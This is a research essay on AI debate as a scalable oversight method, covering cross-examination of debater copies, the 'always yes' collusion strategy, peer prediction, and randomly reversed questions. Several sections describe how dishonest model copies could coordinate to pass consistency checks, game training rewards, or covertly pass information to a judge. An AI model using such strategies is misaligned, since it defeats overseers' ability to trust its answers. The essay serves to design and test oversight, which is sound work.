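Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned this more modest aim into a theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their motivating example is a language model drafting a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Every passage has to be right, but having experts read the entire contract each time the model needs a training signal would be far too expensive. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

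They model the task as a computation that follows written instructions and sometimes has to consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions and represents human judgement. When a debater consults the oracle during training, the model predicts what a person would say, but a real person answers the judge's questions. The number of times the judge consults the oracle is therefore the amount of human labor the debate uses.

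Their definition of debate with cross-examination changes the ordinary rules in two ways. Both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and these copies can't communicate. The judge can also look up selected parts of the transcript instead of reading all of it.

Theorem 5.3 in the paper covers any yes/no problem that a computation can decide in *T* steps with oracle questions of length *l*. For every such problem there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which

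- each honest debater works for O(*T* log *T*) time,
- the judge works for O(*l* log *T*) time, and
- the judge consults the oracle O(1) times.

O(1) means that a person answers a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. The honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In this protocol, Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes out every step of it. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on. The judge reads those entries, checks the step, and rules for Alice if it is right. If "yes" is the true answer, Alice can write the real transcript, and Bob has no wrong step to name. If it is false, every transcript that ends in "yes" contains at least one wrong step, which Bob can find by running the computation himself. The judge has to read at most about *l* entries,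 and each entry's position takes about log *T* bits to write.

Without cross-examination, the paper's best protocol for such problems takes the judge O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses. The debaters repeatedly halve the part of the computation in dispute, and the judge checks a full copy of the memory at every stage. Suppose a review of a long contract keeps 500,000 characters of notes, and no question to a person is longer than 2,000 characters. Ignoring constant factors, cross-examination would then cut the judge's work by a factor of 250.

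This protocol reduces the judge's work by letting the judge read selectively, and nobody questions a copy. A different protocol in the paper, for debates over probabilities, does use copies, to draw random numbers that neither side controls. A written transcript and a snapshot both fix Alice's answers before she knows which step Bob will attack. A transcript is enough when she can write down the whole computation, and a snapshot can replace a transcript that would be too long to write.

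This difference matters when comparing results, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call their 2026 circuit protocol cross-examination. They apply it even to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out the computation the judge would have done, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that place. The judge reads far less, but the problems that debate can settle are the same as before. Debate is supposed to reach NEXP only when copies are questioned about things that nobody has written down.

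Theorem 5.3 avoids the obfuscated arguments problem by excluding the cases where it arises. It applies only if a person with enough time could have checked the entire transcript, so that an honest debater can always find an error by going through the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a powerful system may do useful computations that have no such transcript. They also note that human judgements may be wrong, and that it may be too generous to assume, as their model does, that debaters can predict those judgements very accurately on any question.

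### Agreeing with copies while surprising the opponent

A debater that lies under cross-examination needs its copies to give the same answers, since Bob will expose any contradiction. Bob must also be unable to predict those answers, or he can find the flaw. In the map example, Alice's copies would have to settle on one false coloring that Bob could not predict. But Bob is a copy of the same model, so he can use any method they use to choose the coloring.

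Barnes and colleagues thought a game like this has no equilibrium. They illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and neither team can agree on anything in secret.

If every player picks at random, two teammates match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock would beat a team that picks at random in seven games out of nine, draw one and lose one. But its opponents can respond by always playing paper, the first team then does better with scissors, and the cycle never ends. The authors feared that debaters trained under cross-examination might behave in strange or unstable ways for the same reason.

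Honest debaters don't mind if Bob predicts them. If the map really can be colored, Alice's copies need some obvious rule for choosing among the valid colorings, and Bob gains nothing from knowing it. If honest play were to beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time, two honest debaters would be in equilibrium. The worry that the game has no equilibrium is therefore most pressing where honest play lacks that advantage, and early in training, when both debaters may be dishonest.

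The search for the flaw also depends on Bob knowing how Alice's snapshot would answer. A commenter doubted that being copies is enough, because two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each think about their own and not know what the other had worked out. Someone replied that the debaters could share activations (the intermediate results a model computes as it reads) as well as weights (the numbers it learned in training), which would in effect make them one model with two outputs. The person who replied was fairly unsure about such details, and even less sure whether anything in this direction would work.

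Barnes and colleagues also saw that a losing debater might use cross-examination to delay or confuse the debate until it ends in a draw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes the 2023 protocol for probabilities and shows mathematically that even in a debate that works, a debater can alter its reports slightly, still win, and pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information passed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to contradict itself, but it doesn't stop a consistent debater from choosing what to reveal.

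### What anyone has tested

There is little evidence that cross-examination helps in practice. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed promising in several practical examples, but gave no success rates. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that questioning saved copies enforces a consistent story and was one of the things that made the team's mechanism feel much more promising.

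Their debaters were people, who can't be copied, so the team used the rules of the game to imitate a copy, either by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate or by backtracking. With backtracking, if Alice gives an answer that Bob did not expect, the debate returns to the round his question was about. Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there, so Bob can attack a different part. If a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side could predict every answer it wanted to use, so the debaters had in effect committed to those answers in advance. Backtracking requires good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep doing it forever.

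Questioning an actual copy of a debater is easy when the debater is a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a developer can run several copies of a model, or question the same model after removing the later messages from its context. But no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test snapshot questioning in debates between language models.

Some experiments come close to cross-examining copies of a debater. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its explanation for that answer, then writes yes/no follow-up questions. The program works out how the model should answer them if the explanation is consistent, and compares this with the model's actual answers. This tests for contradictions, but no opponent uses them and no judge decides a debate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight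 Protocols* (2025), the judge can ask a consultant follow-up questions, but none of the listed protocols involves an earlier copy of a debater.

A 2026 result suggests that the value of snapshots may depend heavily on the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used code and logic problems that a program can check, and removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. A debater who speaks only once has little chance to change what its words meant, so snapshots would be of little use there. A fair test of snapshots would need the same conditions as the iceberg debates, which were long, in ordinary language, and about concepts that the judge did not understand.

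Newer theory has moved away from cross-examination for now. Prover-estimator debate, which aims to avoid obfuscated arguments, drops counterarguments. One open problem in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* is how to bring back counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without losing that protection.

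## How "always yes" beats a test of agreement

Barnes and colleagues suggested using a teammate in place of a copy, in a game between two teams of two that they had not yet tested. The debaters are A and B, and their partners are A* and B*.

1. The partners leave the room, and A and B start the debate. They may write notes about what they mean, which both debaters can read but the judge can't.
2. A asks B about something B said in an earlier round, and B answers.
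3. If A suspects that B would have answered differently at the time, A challenges the answer.
4. B* comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to that earlier round, and answers the same question.
5. A* comes in, reads the whole debate, and sees both answers without names on them. A* guesses which one came from B*. If the guess is right, A's team wins the debate.

B* stands in for the snapshot. In the earlier example, B claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". After A attacks the count, B says that the range includes 5. B*, who has not seen the attack, may well say that the range excludes 5. A* has seen the attack and can pick out the answer that looks too convenient. If B meant the same thing all along, the two answers should look alike, and A* can only guess.

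A reader of the writeup pointed out that a guess is right half the time. If a failed challenge carries no penalty, a dishonest team with a 10% chance of persuading the judge should challenge any answer. It wins at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise still has its 10% chance, for a total of 55%. If a failed challenge loses the debate, the team should still challenge, because 50% is better than 10%. The honest team then wins only 45% or 50% of its debates against opponents who have shown nothing about the question, but honest play has to win more than half.

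The same reader found that changing the details does not help much. If identical answers cancel the challenge, a losing team can still issue one so that A* reads the whole debate, and A* may then see a better way to continue. If each debate allows only one challenge, the dishonest team can use it early so that the honest team can't. A longer test would make guessing harder, since the chance of guessing five answers correctly is only 1 in 32. But B may have changed only the one answer that mattered, and on the other four questions A* would be guessing even against a liar.

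### Comparing two yes/no answers

The reader concluded that a team with no real grounds for a challenge should have almost no chance of winning by making one. A commenter then proposed a rule that seems to achieve this. Under this rule, A asks a yes/no question and names an earlier round. B answers the question, B* answers it from B's notes up to that round, and A wins outright if the answers differ.

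Nobody has to guess any more, so A gains nothing by challenging a consistent B. A* also stays out of the room, so B can challenge A later in the same debate. In the example, A asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. B says yes, B* says no, and the debate ends without the judge weighing anything.

The next reply pointed out that B and B* can both answer "yes" to every question. Their answers then never differ, so A can never win under the rule, even if neither B nor B* understands the question.

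This does better than honesty. Suppose that an honest debater and an honest partner each give the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

The honest team therefore loses 9.5% of challenges, while the team that always says "yes" loses none. If the opponent can keep challenging, the honest team is more likely than not to lose within seven questions and has a 63% chance of losing within ten. A debater trained under this rule would get more reward by ignoring the questions than by answering them carefully.

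Careless errors are fairly easy to reduce when the debaters are language models. If each side uses the majority answer of five copies, and the copies make errors independently, an error rate of 5% falls to about 0.1%, and two honest majorities differ only once in about 430 challenges. Majority voting brings honesty close to the score for "always yes" but can't raise it any higher, because "always yes" already produces perfect agreement.

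### Other ways to agree without answering

Always saying "yes" is the simplest fixed answering pattern, and it produces obvious contradictions. B says "yes" when A asks whether the range includes 5, and "yes" again when A asks whether it excludes 5. The rule can't detect this contradiction because it only compares two answers to the same question.

A team can also use a rule that turns questions into answers, such as "yes" if the question has an even number of words and "no" if it has an odd number. B and B* still agree every time, but their answers now mix "yes" and "no", so they look much more natural. Human partners would have to arrange the rule before the debate or put it in the notes. Copies of a language model may not need to arrange anything, because a feature of the wording that pushes one copy towards "yes" will usually push the other the same way.

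Refusing to commit is different, because the debater gives no answer to check. In one of the physics debates, a debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and then posed a new question. A strict yes/no rule forbids this. If the rule allows "neither", B and B* can both keep saying "neither" and never differ. Ordinary cross-examination at least lets the opponent quote the refusal.

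### Making "yes" the wrong answer

Someone answered the "always yes" objection by saying that cross-examination is also a way to advance an argument. If A expects B to say "yes", A can word the question so that "yes" helps A. The person added that there was still "something weird here".

The reply is right for a debater who really does say "yes" to everything. A can ask whether the range excludes 5, and B's "yes" makes the count of two primes false. A could even ask whether there are only four primes up to 10, and B would concede the debate by saying "yes".

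The reply works especially well for questions about meaning. B decides whether its phrase "between 5 and 10" includes 5, so any answer that B has to stand by is useful to A, even if B chose it by counting words. A only needs to know which part of the argument to attack. But when the question is about a fact, the judge learns nothing about that fact from an answer that ignores it.

But this defense doesn't rely on the mismatch rule. A wins because the judge reads B's answer and holds B to it, which is how cross-examination already worked. A also has to predict the answer, which is easy if B always says "yes" and harder if B follows an agreed rule, although a copy of the same model might be able to predict it. B can improve the pattern by saying "yes" except where "yes" would clearly hurt. B* can usually recognize those cases from the question and the early notes, so the two still agree.

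A's best response to "always yes" is to ask several related questions and show the judge where the answers conflict. This makes "always yes" a poor strategy when the judge reads the answers, but the mismatch rule was attractive because it didn't require the judge to read them.

### Questions that honest copies answer differently

The commenter who proposed the mismatch rule had already noticed the opposite problem. A could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that an honest B and B* might well answer it differently. The commenter was thinking of more sophisticated versions of the question about a tree falling in a forest.

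If B and B* each say "yes" with probability *p*, independently, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 9.5% when *p* is 0.95 and rises to 50% when *p* is 0.5. In the iceberg debate, A might ask whether "weight" allows for the slight buoyancy of the surrounding air. An honest B who has never thought about it may say either, and so may B*. A then has about an even chance of winning outright, the same as blind guessing gave under the previous rule. Taking the majority of several copies doesn't help here, because if each copy is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", so is the majority.

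The team that always says "yes" is also immune to obscure questions. Letting B answer "I hadn't decided" would protect honest teams, but also teams that refuse to commit. The judge could throw out irrelevant questions, but would then have to decide what is relevant to an argument they don't fully understand.

### Paying people to agree

Since the early 2000s, economists have studied the very similar problem of getting honest reports when nobody can check each one. For example, a website may want ratings of restaurants or sellers, or a large online course may want students to grade each other's essays. Methods called peer prediction pay each person according to how their report compares with other people's.

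*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why paying buyers simply for agreeing with each other fails. Someone who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so expects to earn more by hiding the bad experience. In the paper's numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who disliked the product should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so falsely reporting "liked it" is more likely to match the next buyer's report than telling the truth.

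In their remedy, the website uses each buyer's report to estimate how likely the next buyer is to report "liked it", then pays the first buyer according to how accurate that estimate proves. With a logarithmic score, where results nearer zero are better, the buyer who disliked the product can expect −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for lying. If everyone else is honest, a buyer does best by being honest too.

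But the other buyers may not be honest. If all buyers say "liked it" whatever happened, the same formula pays each of them −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. No buyer gains by being the only one to change. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls this an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that reports do not depend on what people observed. It cites a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings that when two people answer one question with two possible answers, any payment rule that uses only their reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. B and B* are in the same position when they answer one yes/no question.

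People find these equilibria in experiments. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues, each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players by comparing their claims. In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone was honest, $1.20 if everyone said "gummy bears" and $1.50 if everyone said "M&M's". The share of groups in which everyone always said "M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. The players could not talk to each other, so they learned the pattern from the payments and a summary of earlier claims, roughly as a model in training would.

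Removing the reward for constant answers did not make the players honest. Two further versions used payments that made it unprofitable for everyone to give the same answer. Groups mostly stopped doing that, but no group settled on honest play. When players instead received a flat $0.90 whatever they said, two thirds of them told the truth in every round. But telling the truth took these players no effort, so a flat payment might work much less well for essays that take an hour to grade.

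### Subtracting agreement on unrelated questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a correction that compares agreement across several questions. When two people look at the essays they judge, their verdicts should match more often on the same essay than on different essays. If they both always say "good", their verdicts match equally often in both cases.

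Each person's reward for a shared question is therefore

*R* = *A* − *B*

where *A* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. *B* is the agreement to expect by chance. If one person says "yes" to a fraction *x* of some other questions, and the second says "yes" to a fraction *y* of a separate set, then

*B* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) describes the smallest version, which needs only two questions. A person gains a point if their answer to the second question matches the other person's answer to it, and loses a point if their answer matches the other person's answer to the first.

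The table shows the correction applied to B and B*, assuming that the true answer to half the questions is "yes" and that honest answers are wrong 5% of the time.

| How B and B* answer | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on unrelated questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honestly | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Honestly, then both reverse the answer | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
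| By an agreed rule that gives "yes" half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always answering "yes" now scores zero, while answering honestly scores about 0.4. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium gives a higher score than honest effort. Reversing every answer gives the same score as honesty, but a judge who knew about the reversal could still recover the truth.

There is also some evidence that people who adjust their behavior gradually would move away from uninformative answers under this correction. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies people who observe something on a continuous scale, such as how noisy a restaurant is, but can report only "high" or "low". In its main example, they drift towards an informative way of reporting unless they start exactly at an uninformative one. But they end up saying "high" half the time, so "high" comes to mean noisier than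 the typical restaurant, whatever the question originally meant. If the meaning of "yes" shifted this way in a debate, it could easily mislead the judge.

### What copies can coordinate on

The last row of the table shows the serious problem, which is that a team that answers by counting the words in the question earns more than an honest team, even after the correction. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoided this by assuming that people don't know who else is answering the same question and so cannot collude. That assumption fails here because B and B* are partners, and in a debate between AI systems they are copies of one model.

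Graders may not need a secret plan to collude. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that a student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If everyone grades by length, their grades agree closely but still vary from essay to essay, so a correction based on other essays can't detect the collusion. Gao and colleagues prove that a payment rule based only on the reports, without advance information about how they should be distributed, can never guarantee that honesty pays best, because it can't distinguish the feature people are supposed to report from one that is merely easy to see.

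Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend having a teaching assistant grade a random few of the essays and rewarding students more for matching those grades. Students receive a fixed amount for all the other essays. Grading honestly is then a student's best strategy whatever the other students do, and the method needs fewer trusted grades than the peer-prediction schemes they compared it with. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown could point to a system of this kind that had run for three years in a large class.

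In a debate, the judge could likewise check a few of B's answers at random. This would work for a claim that 8 and 6 make 17, but not for claims too large for the judge to check. And if A asks what B meant by a phrase, no teaching assistant can know the answer.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models that write out their reasoning. Several models answer the same question. A small model, which the paper calls the expert, first estimates how likely one of these answers is without any help, then estimates it again after reading an answer from another model. The second model's reward is the improvement:

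log Pr(target answer | source answer) − log Pr(target answer)

The subtraction serves much the same purpose as Dasgupta and Ghosh's *B*. If every model always writes "yes" and the expert knows this, the expert predicts "yes" with certainty from the start, so reading another "yes" can't improve its prediction. An expert that doesn't know this could still treat the match as informative.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

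This is encouraging for supervision by weak models, but it offers little evidence about a test that compares B with B*. The theorems cover one participant who starts to deceive while the others stay honest. They don't cover collusion, and B and B* are on the same side from the start. When Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four, an expert with 7 billion parameters rewarded deception once at least half the group was deceptive. A much smaller expert mostly still favored honesty, with mixed results when three of the four were deceptive. The training also used a fixed set of answers, so the model couldn't try empty answers and learn which ones scored well.

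In debate, an opponent writes the questions, which is a difficulty these studies didn't face. Suppose A asks only questions whose true answer is "yes". Honest copies say "yes" 95% of the time, so they agree 90.5% of the time, whether they answer the same question or unrelated ones. Their reward under Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction is therefore 0, the same as a team earns by saying "yes" without reading the questions. Honest teams earn 0.405 only if the true answers are evenly split, and B can't control that. Randomly reversing half the questions would split the true answers evenly, whatever A asks.

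## Randomly reversing the question

The commenter who raised the "always yes" objection also suggested a fix. For example, in a guessing game where one player has something in mind and the other asks about it, one copy could be asked whether B thinks the animal is a dog, and the other whether B thinks it is not a dog. A team that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself.

### Orientation and decoded answers

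A question's orientation is whether a copy gets it in plain or negated form. The decoded answer is the claim a reply expresses, given that orientation.

| Question | Reply | Decoded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the animal a dog? | Yes | It is a dog |
| Is the animal a dog? | No | It is not a dog |
| Is the animal not a dog? | Yes | It is not a dog |
| Is the animal not a dog? | No | It is a dog |

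The protocol compares the decoded answers rather than the literal words. Honest copies that both have a dog in mind therefore pass, even though they say "yes" to the plain question and "no" to the negated one.

If exactly one copy always gets the negated form, saying "yes" twice now fails every time. But the team can agree that B says "yes" and B* says "no". These replies always pass, even if the protocol chooses at random which copy gets the negated form. If B* gets it, both replies mean "it is a dog". If B gets it, both mean "it is not a dog". Even two copies of one model can tell which role they have, because B has seen the whole debate and B* only its beginning.

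To close this gap, the protocol can flip a separate hidden coin for each copy.

| B's question | B*'s question | Both say "yes" | B says "yes", B* says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Pass | Fail |
| Plain | Negated | Fail | Pass |
| Negated | Plain | Fail | Pass |
| Negated | Negated | Pass | Fail |

Each pair of replies passes in two of the four equally likely cases. To see that this holds for every such strategy, write *r* = 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and *o* = 1 for a negated question and 0 for a plain one. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. A decoded answer is then *r* ⊕ *o*, and the two copies pass when

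*r*(B) ⊕ *r*(B*) = *o*(B) ⊕ *o*(B*)

The right-hand side is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the replies don't depend on the coins, the left-hand side matches it half the time, whatever the team has agreed to say. If the coins are flipped again for each of *k* questions, the team passes all of them with probability 1/2^*k*, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten questions.

The same result holds if B always gets the plain form and only B*'s orientation is random, because the right-hand side is still a fair coin flip. This version may be more practical, since the judge sees B's answer and can read it without decoding it.

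### Recognizing a reversed question

The protocol can hide the coin flips from the copies, but it has to show them the question. An honest copy has to detect the word "not" to answer correctly, so a dishonest copy can detect it too.

Suppose a team decides always to affirm the question A originally wrote, whatever the truth. Each copy recognizes the orientation with probability *q* and otherwise gets it backwards. The team passes if both copies are right about the orientation or both are wrong:

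*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This is 0.5 when the copies can only guess. At *q* = 0.9 it is 0.82, and the team passes ten questions in a row about 14% of the time. At *q* = 0.99 the team passes ten in a row about 82% of the time.

Recognizing a reversed question doesn't require understanding it. Suppose the agreed rule is to say "yes" to questions with an even number of words. "Is the animal a dog?" has five words and gets "no", while "Is the animal not a dog?" has six and gets "yes". Both replies mean that the animal is not a dog. The word that reverses the question also reverses the reply, so the rule passes every time.

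Language models seem to detect a negation much more reliably than they answer a negated prompt correctly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. All six detected the negation more than 95% of the time, but Llama 3.1 preferred a correct answer on only 54.6% of negated prompts, against 95.5% of plain ones. This is a problem for this test, because a dishonest copy only has to detect the "not", while an honest one has to work out how it changes the answer.

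Pairs of opposite words remove this clue. "Is the number odd?" and "Is the number even?" are equally long, and neither contains a "not". If people write both questions equally often, the wording gives no hint of which came first, and *q* falls to one half. Questions with "not" lack this symmetry because people rarely put a "not" in their original question.

But a team can agree on a claim without knowing which form A wrote. If B and B* decide that every number is odd, they say "yes" to "Is the number odd?" and "no" to "Is the number even?", and always pass. Reversing the question can't prevent this; it only ensures that a team with consistent answers has committed to a claim, which A can compare with the team's other claims.

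For example, A can ask whether the number is odd, whether it is greater than 6, and whether exactly one of those two statements is true. The first two answers determine the third, so a team that answers yes to all three has contradicted itself, and A can show this without knowing the number. A team that has settled on 9 when the true number is 8 will answer all three questions consistently, so A has to find something that rules out 9.

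### The same device in proof checking

Complexity theorists had already met a version of the "always yes" problem in probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written so that a checker can test them by reading a few randomly chosen places. The proofs in Håstad's *Some optimal inapproximability results* (2002) contain "long codes". The long code of a solution is a table of the answers to every possible yes/no question about it. For example, a solution of three binary digits has eight possible values, so there are 2^8 = 256 different yes/no questions about it, and its long code has 256 entries.

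A cheat can fill the table with "yes". *Tutorial on Approximability of CSPs* (Guruswami, 2011) describes a test that reads three entries and accepts if at least one is "yes", which this table always passes. Guruswami explains that a simple technique called folding solves the problem. For each entry, the checker tosses a coin to decide whether to read it directly or to read the entry for the opposite question and reverse the answer. A genuine table gives the same values either way. With the all-"yes" table, each value is now "no" half the time. All three are "no" with probability 1/8, so the table passes with probability 7/8, no better than random entries.

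Håstad's version needs no coin. For each pair of opposite questions, the checker uses only one of the two entries and works out the other by reversing it. If *A*(*f*) is the answer to question *f*, and a minus sign stands for the opposite, the folded table always satisfies

*A*(−*f*) = −*A*(*f*)

Half the answers in such a table are "yes" and half are "no", so the table can't give the same answer to every question. Håstad credits the idea to Bellare and colleagues, and theorists still use it. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) folds its tables in the same way and corrects an earlier account of which question in each pair to keep.

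Folding doesn't guarantee honest answers, because a cheat can still answer one question in each pair arbitrarily, so other checks have to catch that. In Guruswami's test for linear equations, the checker reads three related entries, much like the three questions about the number. Without folding, an all-"no" table passes this check, since "no" is the correct answer to all three questions when the number is even and no greater than 6. But if the checker reverses all three questions, three "no" replies mean that the number is odd, that it is greater than 6, and that exactly one of these is true, which is impossible. Guruswami's checker uses the reversed questions half the time, so an all-"no" table passes with probability one half, just as a team that ignores orientation does in a debate.

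Håstad also describes a game with two provers who, like B and B*, may agree on anything beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. The checker picks a condition on three unknown values. One prover gives all three values, and the other gives one of them without being told which condition it comes from. They pass only if they agree on the shared value and the three values satisfy the condition. A test that only compares B with B* lacks the second requirement. That requirement works in the proof because the checker can verify each small condition directly, but a judge in a debate can do this only for claims that are small enough.

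### Questions that reverse cleanly

The comparison is fair only if exactly one of the two forms is true. The original dog example fails this requirement because, if B hasn't decided on an animal, B thinks neither that it is a dog nor that it is not a dog. Honest copies would say "no" to both questions, and the protocol would count this as a contradiction. "Is it false that B thinks the animal is a dog?" would be a proper reversal, though it is harder to read.

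Opposite words also often leave cases that neither word fits. Every whole number is odd or even, but a person may be neither tall nor short. If the papers on a topic are evenly divided over a claim, neither "most" nor "few" of them support it. "Includes" and "excludes" work well for questions about what "between 5 and 10" covers, or whether "the iceberg" covers the trapped air. They don't work for asking whether an argument uses "weight" in its ordinary sense, because the argument may use the word in two senses or never rely on the difference between them.

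The commenter noted that A could ask only questions that are easy to reverse, but that this would limit A's ability to catch trickery. This matters most when B's argument is vague, because that is when A most needs to ask what B meant and when a clear pair of opposites is hardest to find.

If A writes the reversed question, a dishonest A can choose wording that honest copies will probably misread. The protocol could instead have a separate model write the reversed question, or let B's side approve both forms before the coin flips. B could then reject questions to avoid answering them, so the judge might need to see any refusals.

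### What reversal costs honest debaters

Honest copies make mistakes too, and they probably make more of them on negated questions. Suppose they get 2% of plain questions and 10% of negated ones wrong, with independent errors. When one copy gets each form, their decoded answers differ if exactly one of them is wrong:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.116

If one mismatch decided the debate, an honest team would therefore lose 11.6% of challenges, or 11.3% with an independent coin for each copy. Both rates are too high when an opponent can challenge as often as it likes.

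A threshold over many questions works much better. Suppose A asks 20 questions, flipping new coins for each one, and B's team fails only if at least six pairs of decoded answers differ. The honest team fails about 2% of the time. A team whose replies ignore orientation has a mismatch on half the questions on average and passes about 2% of the time.

The threshold doesn't help much against a team that can recognize orientation. If each copy recognizes it 90% of the time, the copies' answers differ on 18% of questions, and the team passes the 20-question test about 86% of the time. Distinguishing this team from the honest team with the same 2% error rates would take roughly 460 questions.

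Obscure questions are also still a problem, because honest copies that are guessing would almost certainly fail the 20-question test. Recording mismatches separately for same-orientation and different-orientation pairs can partly diagnose this.

| How B and B* answer | Mismatches, same orientation | Mismatches, different orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0% | 100% |
| B says "yes", B* says "no" | 100% | 0% |
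| Separate coin tosses | 50% | 50% |
| Honestly, with the error rates above | 11.0% | 11.6% |

Copies that always say "yes" produce a very different pattern of answers from copies that guess. But if the protocol excuses guessing, a dishonest team can answer at random whenever it wants to avoid a question. An undecided honest copy may also favour "yes" or "no", which makes it look like a copy that ignores the question. How often this happens depends on how people and models respond to reversed questions.

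### Reverse-worded items in surveys

Survey researchers have used the same idea for decades. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence. A questionnaire about tiredness may therefore include both "I feel tired" and "I feel fit", and someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, argue that reverse wording exposes acquiescence but doesn't prevent it. If a person agrees with both a statement and its reverse, the researcher can't interpret the answers, which could come from acquiescence, inattention or confusion about one of the statements. *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* also identifies these three causes and notes that they produce the same observed result.

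Van Sonderen and colleagues tested reversed wording on 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who had completed a 20-item fatigue questionnaire with ten items worded in the opposite direction. They paired items with similar content and opposite wording, such as "Physically I feel only able to do a little" and "Physically I can take on a lot". After allowing for the reversal, they counted answers at least three points apart on the five-point scale as suspicious, and found them in 2.0% to 9.9% of patients, depending on the pair. The reversed pairs agreed no better than pairs worded in the same direction about slightly different things, though they should have if reversed wording did no harm. The researchers concluded that inattention and confusion were distorting the scores, and that ten items worded in one direction would produce fewer mistakes.

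Negation appears to be a particularly poor way to reverse an item. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 2,000 survey items in which 81% of the reversed ones were negations. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* say that reversed items can help control acquiescence, but recommend using them sparingly and warn that a simple "not" increases the risk of confusion. For example, in *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, the item "My life has no clear purpose" was close to a plain negation of another item, and it performed so poorly that the researchers recommended removing it.

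These results call for caution in interpreting a mismatch, but a debate has some advantages over a questionnaire. A protocol can put each form of the question to a fresh copy of the debater that hasn't seen the other form, and it can repeat the test hundreds of times without fatigue. However, a debater in training earns reward for defeating the test, which survey respondents rarely have a reason to do.

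### How language models answer reversed questions

Recent models handle a single negation fairly well on simple logic. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 basic questions and several reformulations of each. One question asks whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that the ground is wet if it is raining. The negated version asks "Is the ground not wet?" The table gives the error rates they measured and the mismatch rate these would imply for two honest copies that make independent errors.

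| Model | Errors on plain questions | Errors on negated questions | Implied mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.9% | 3.1% | 7.7% |

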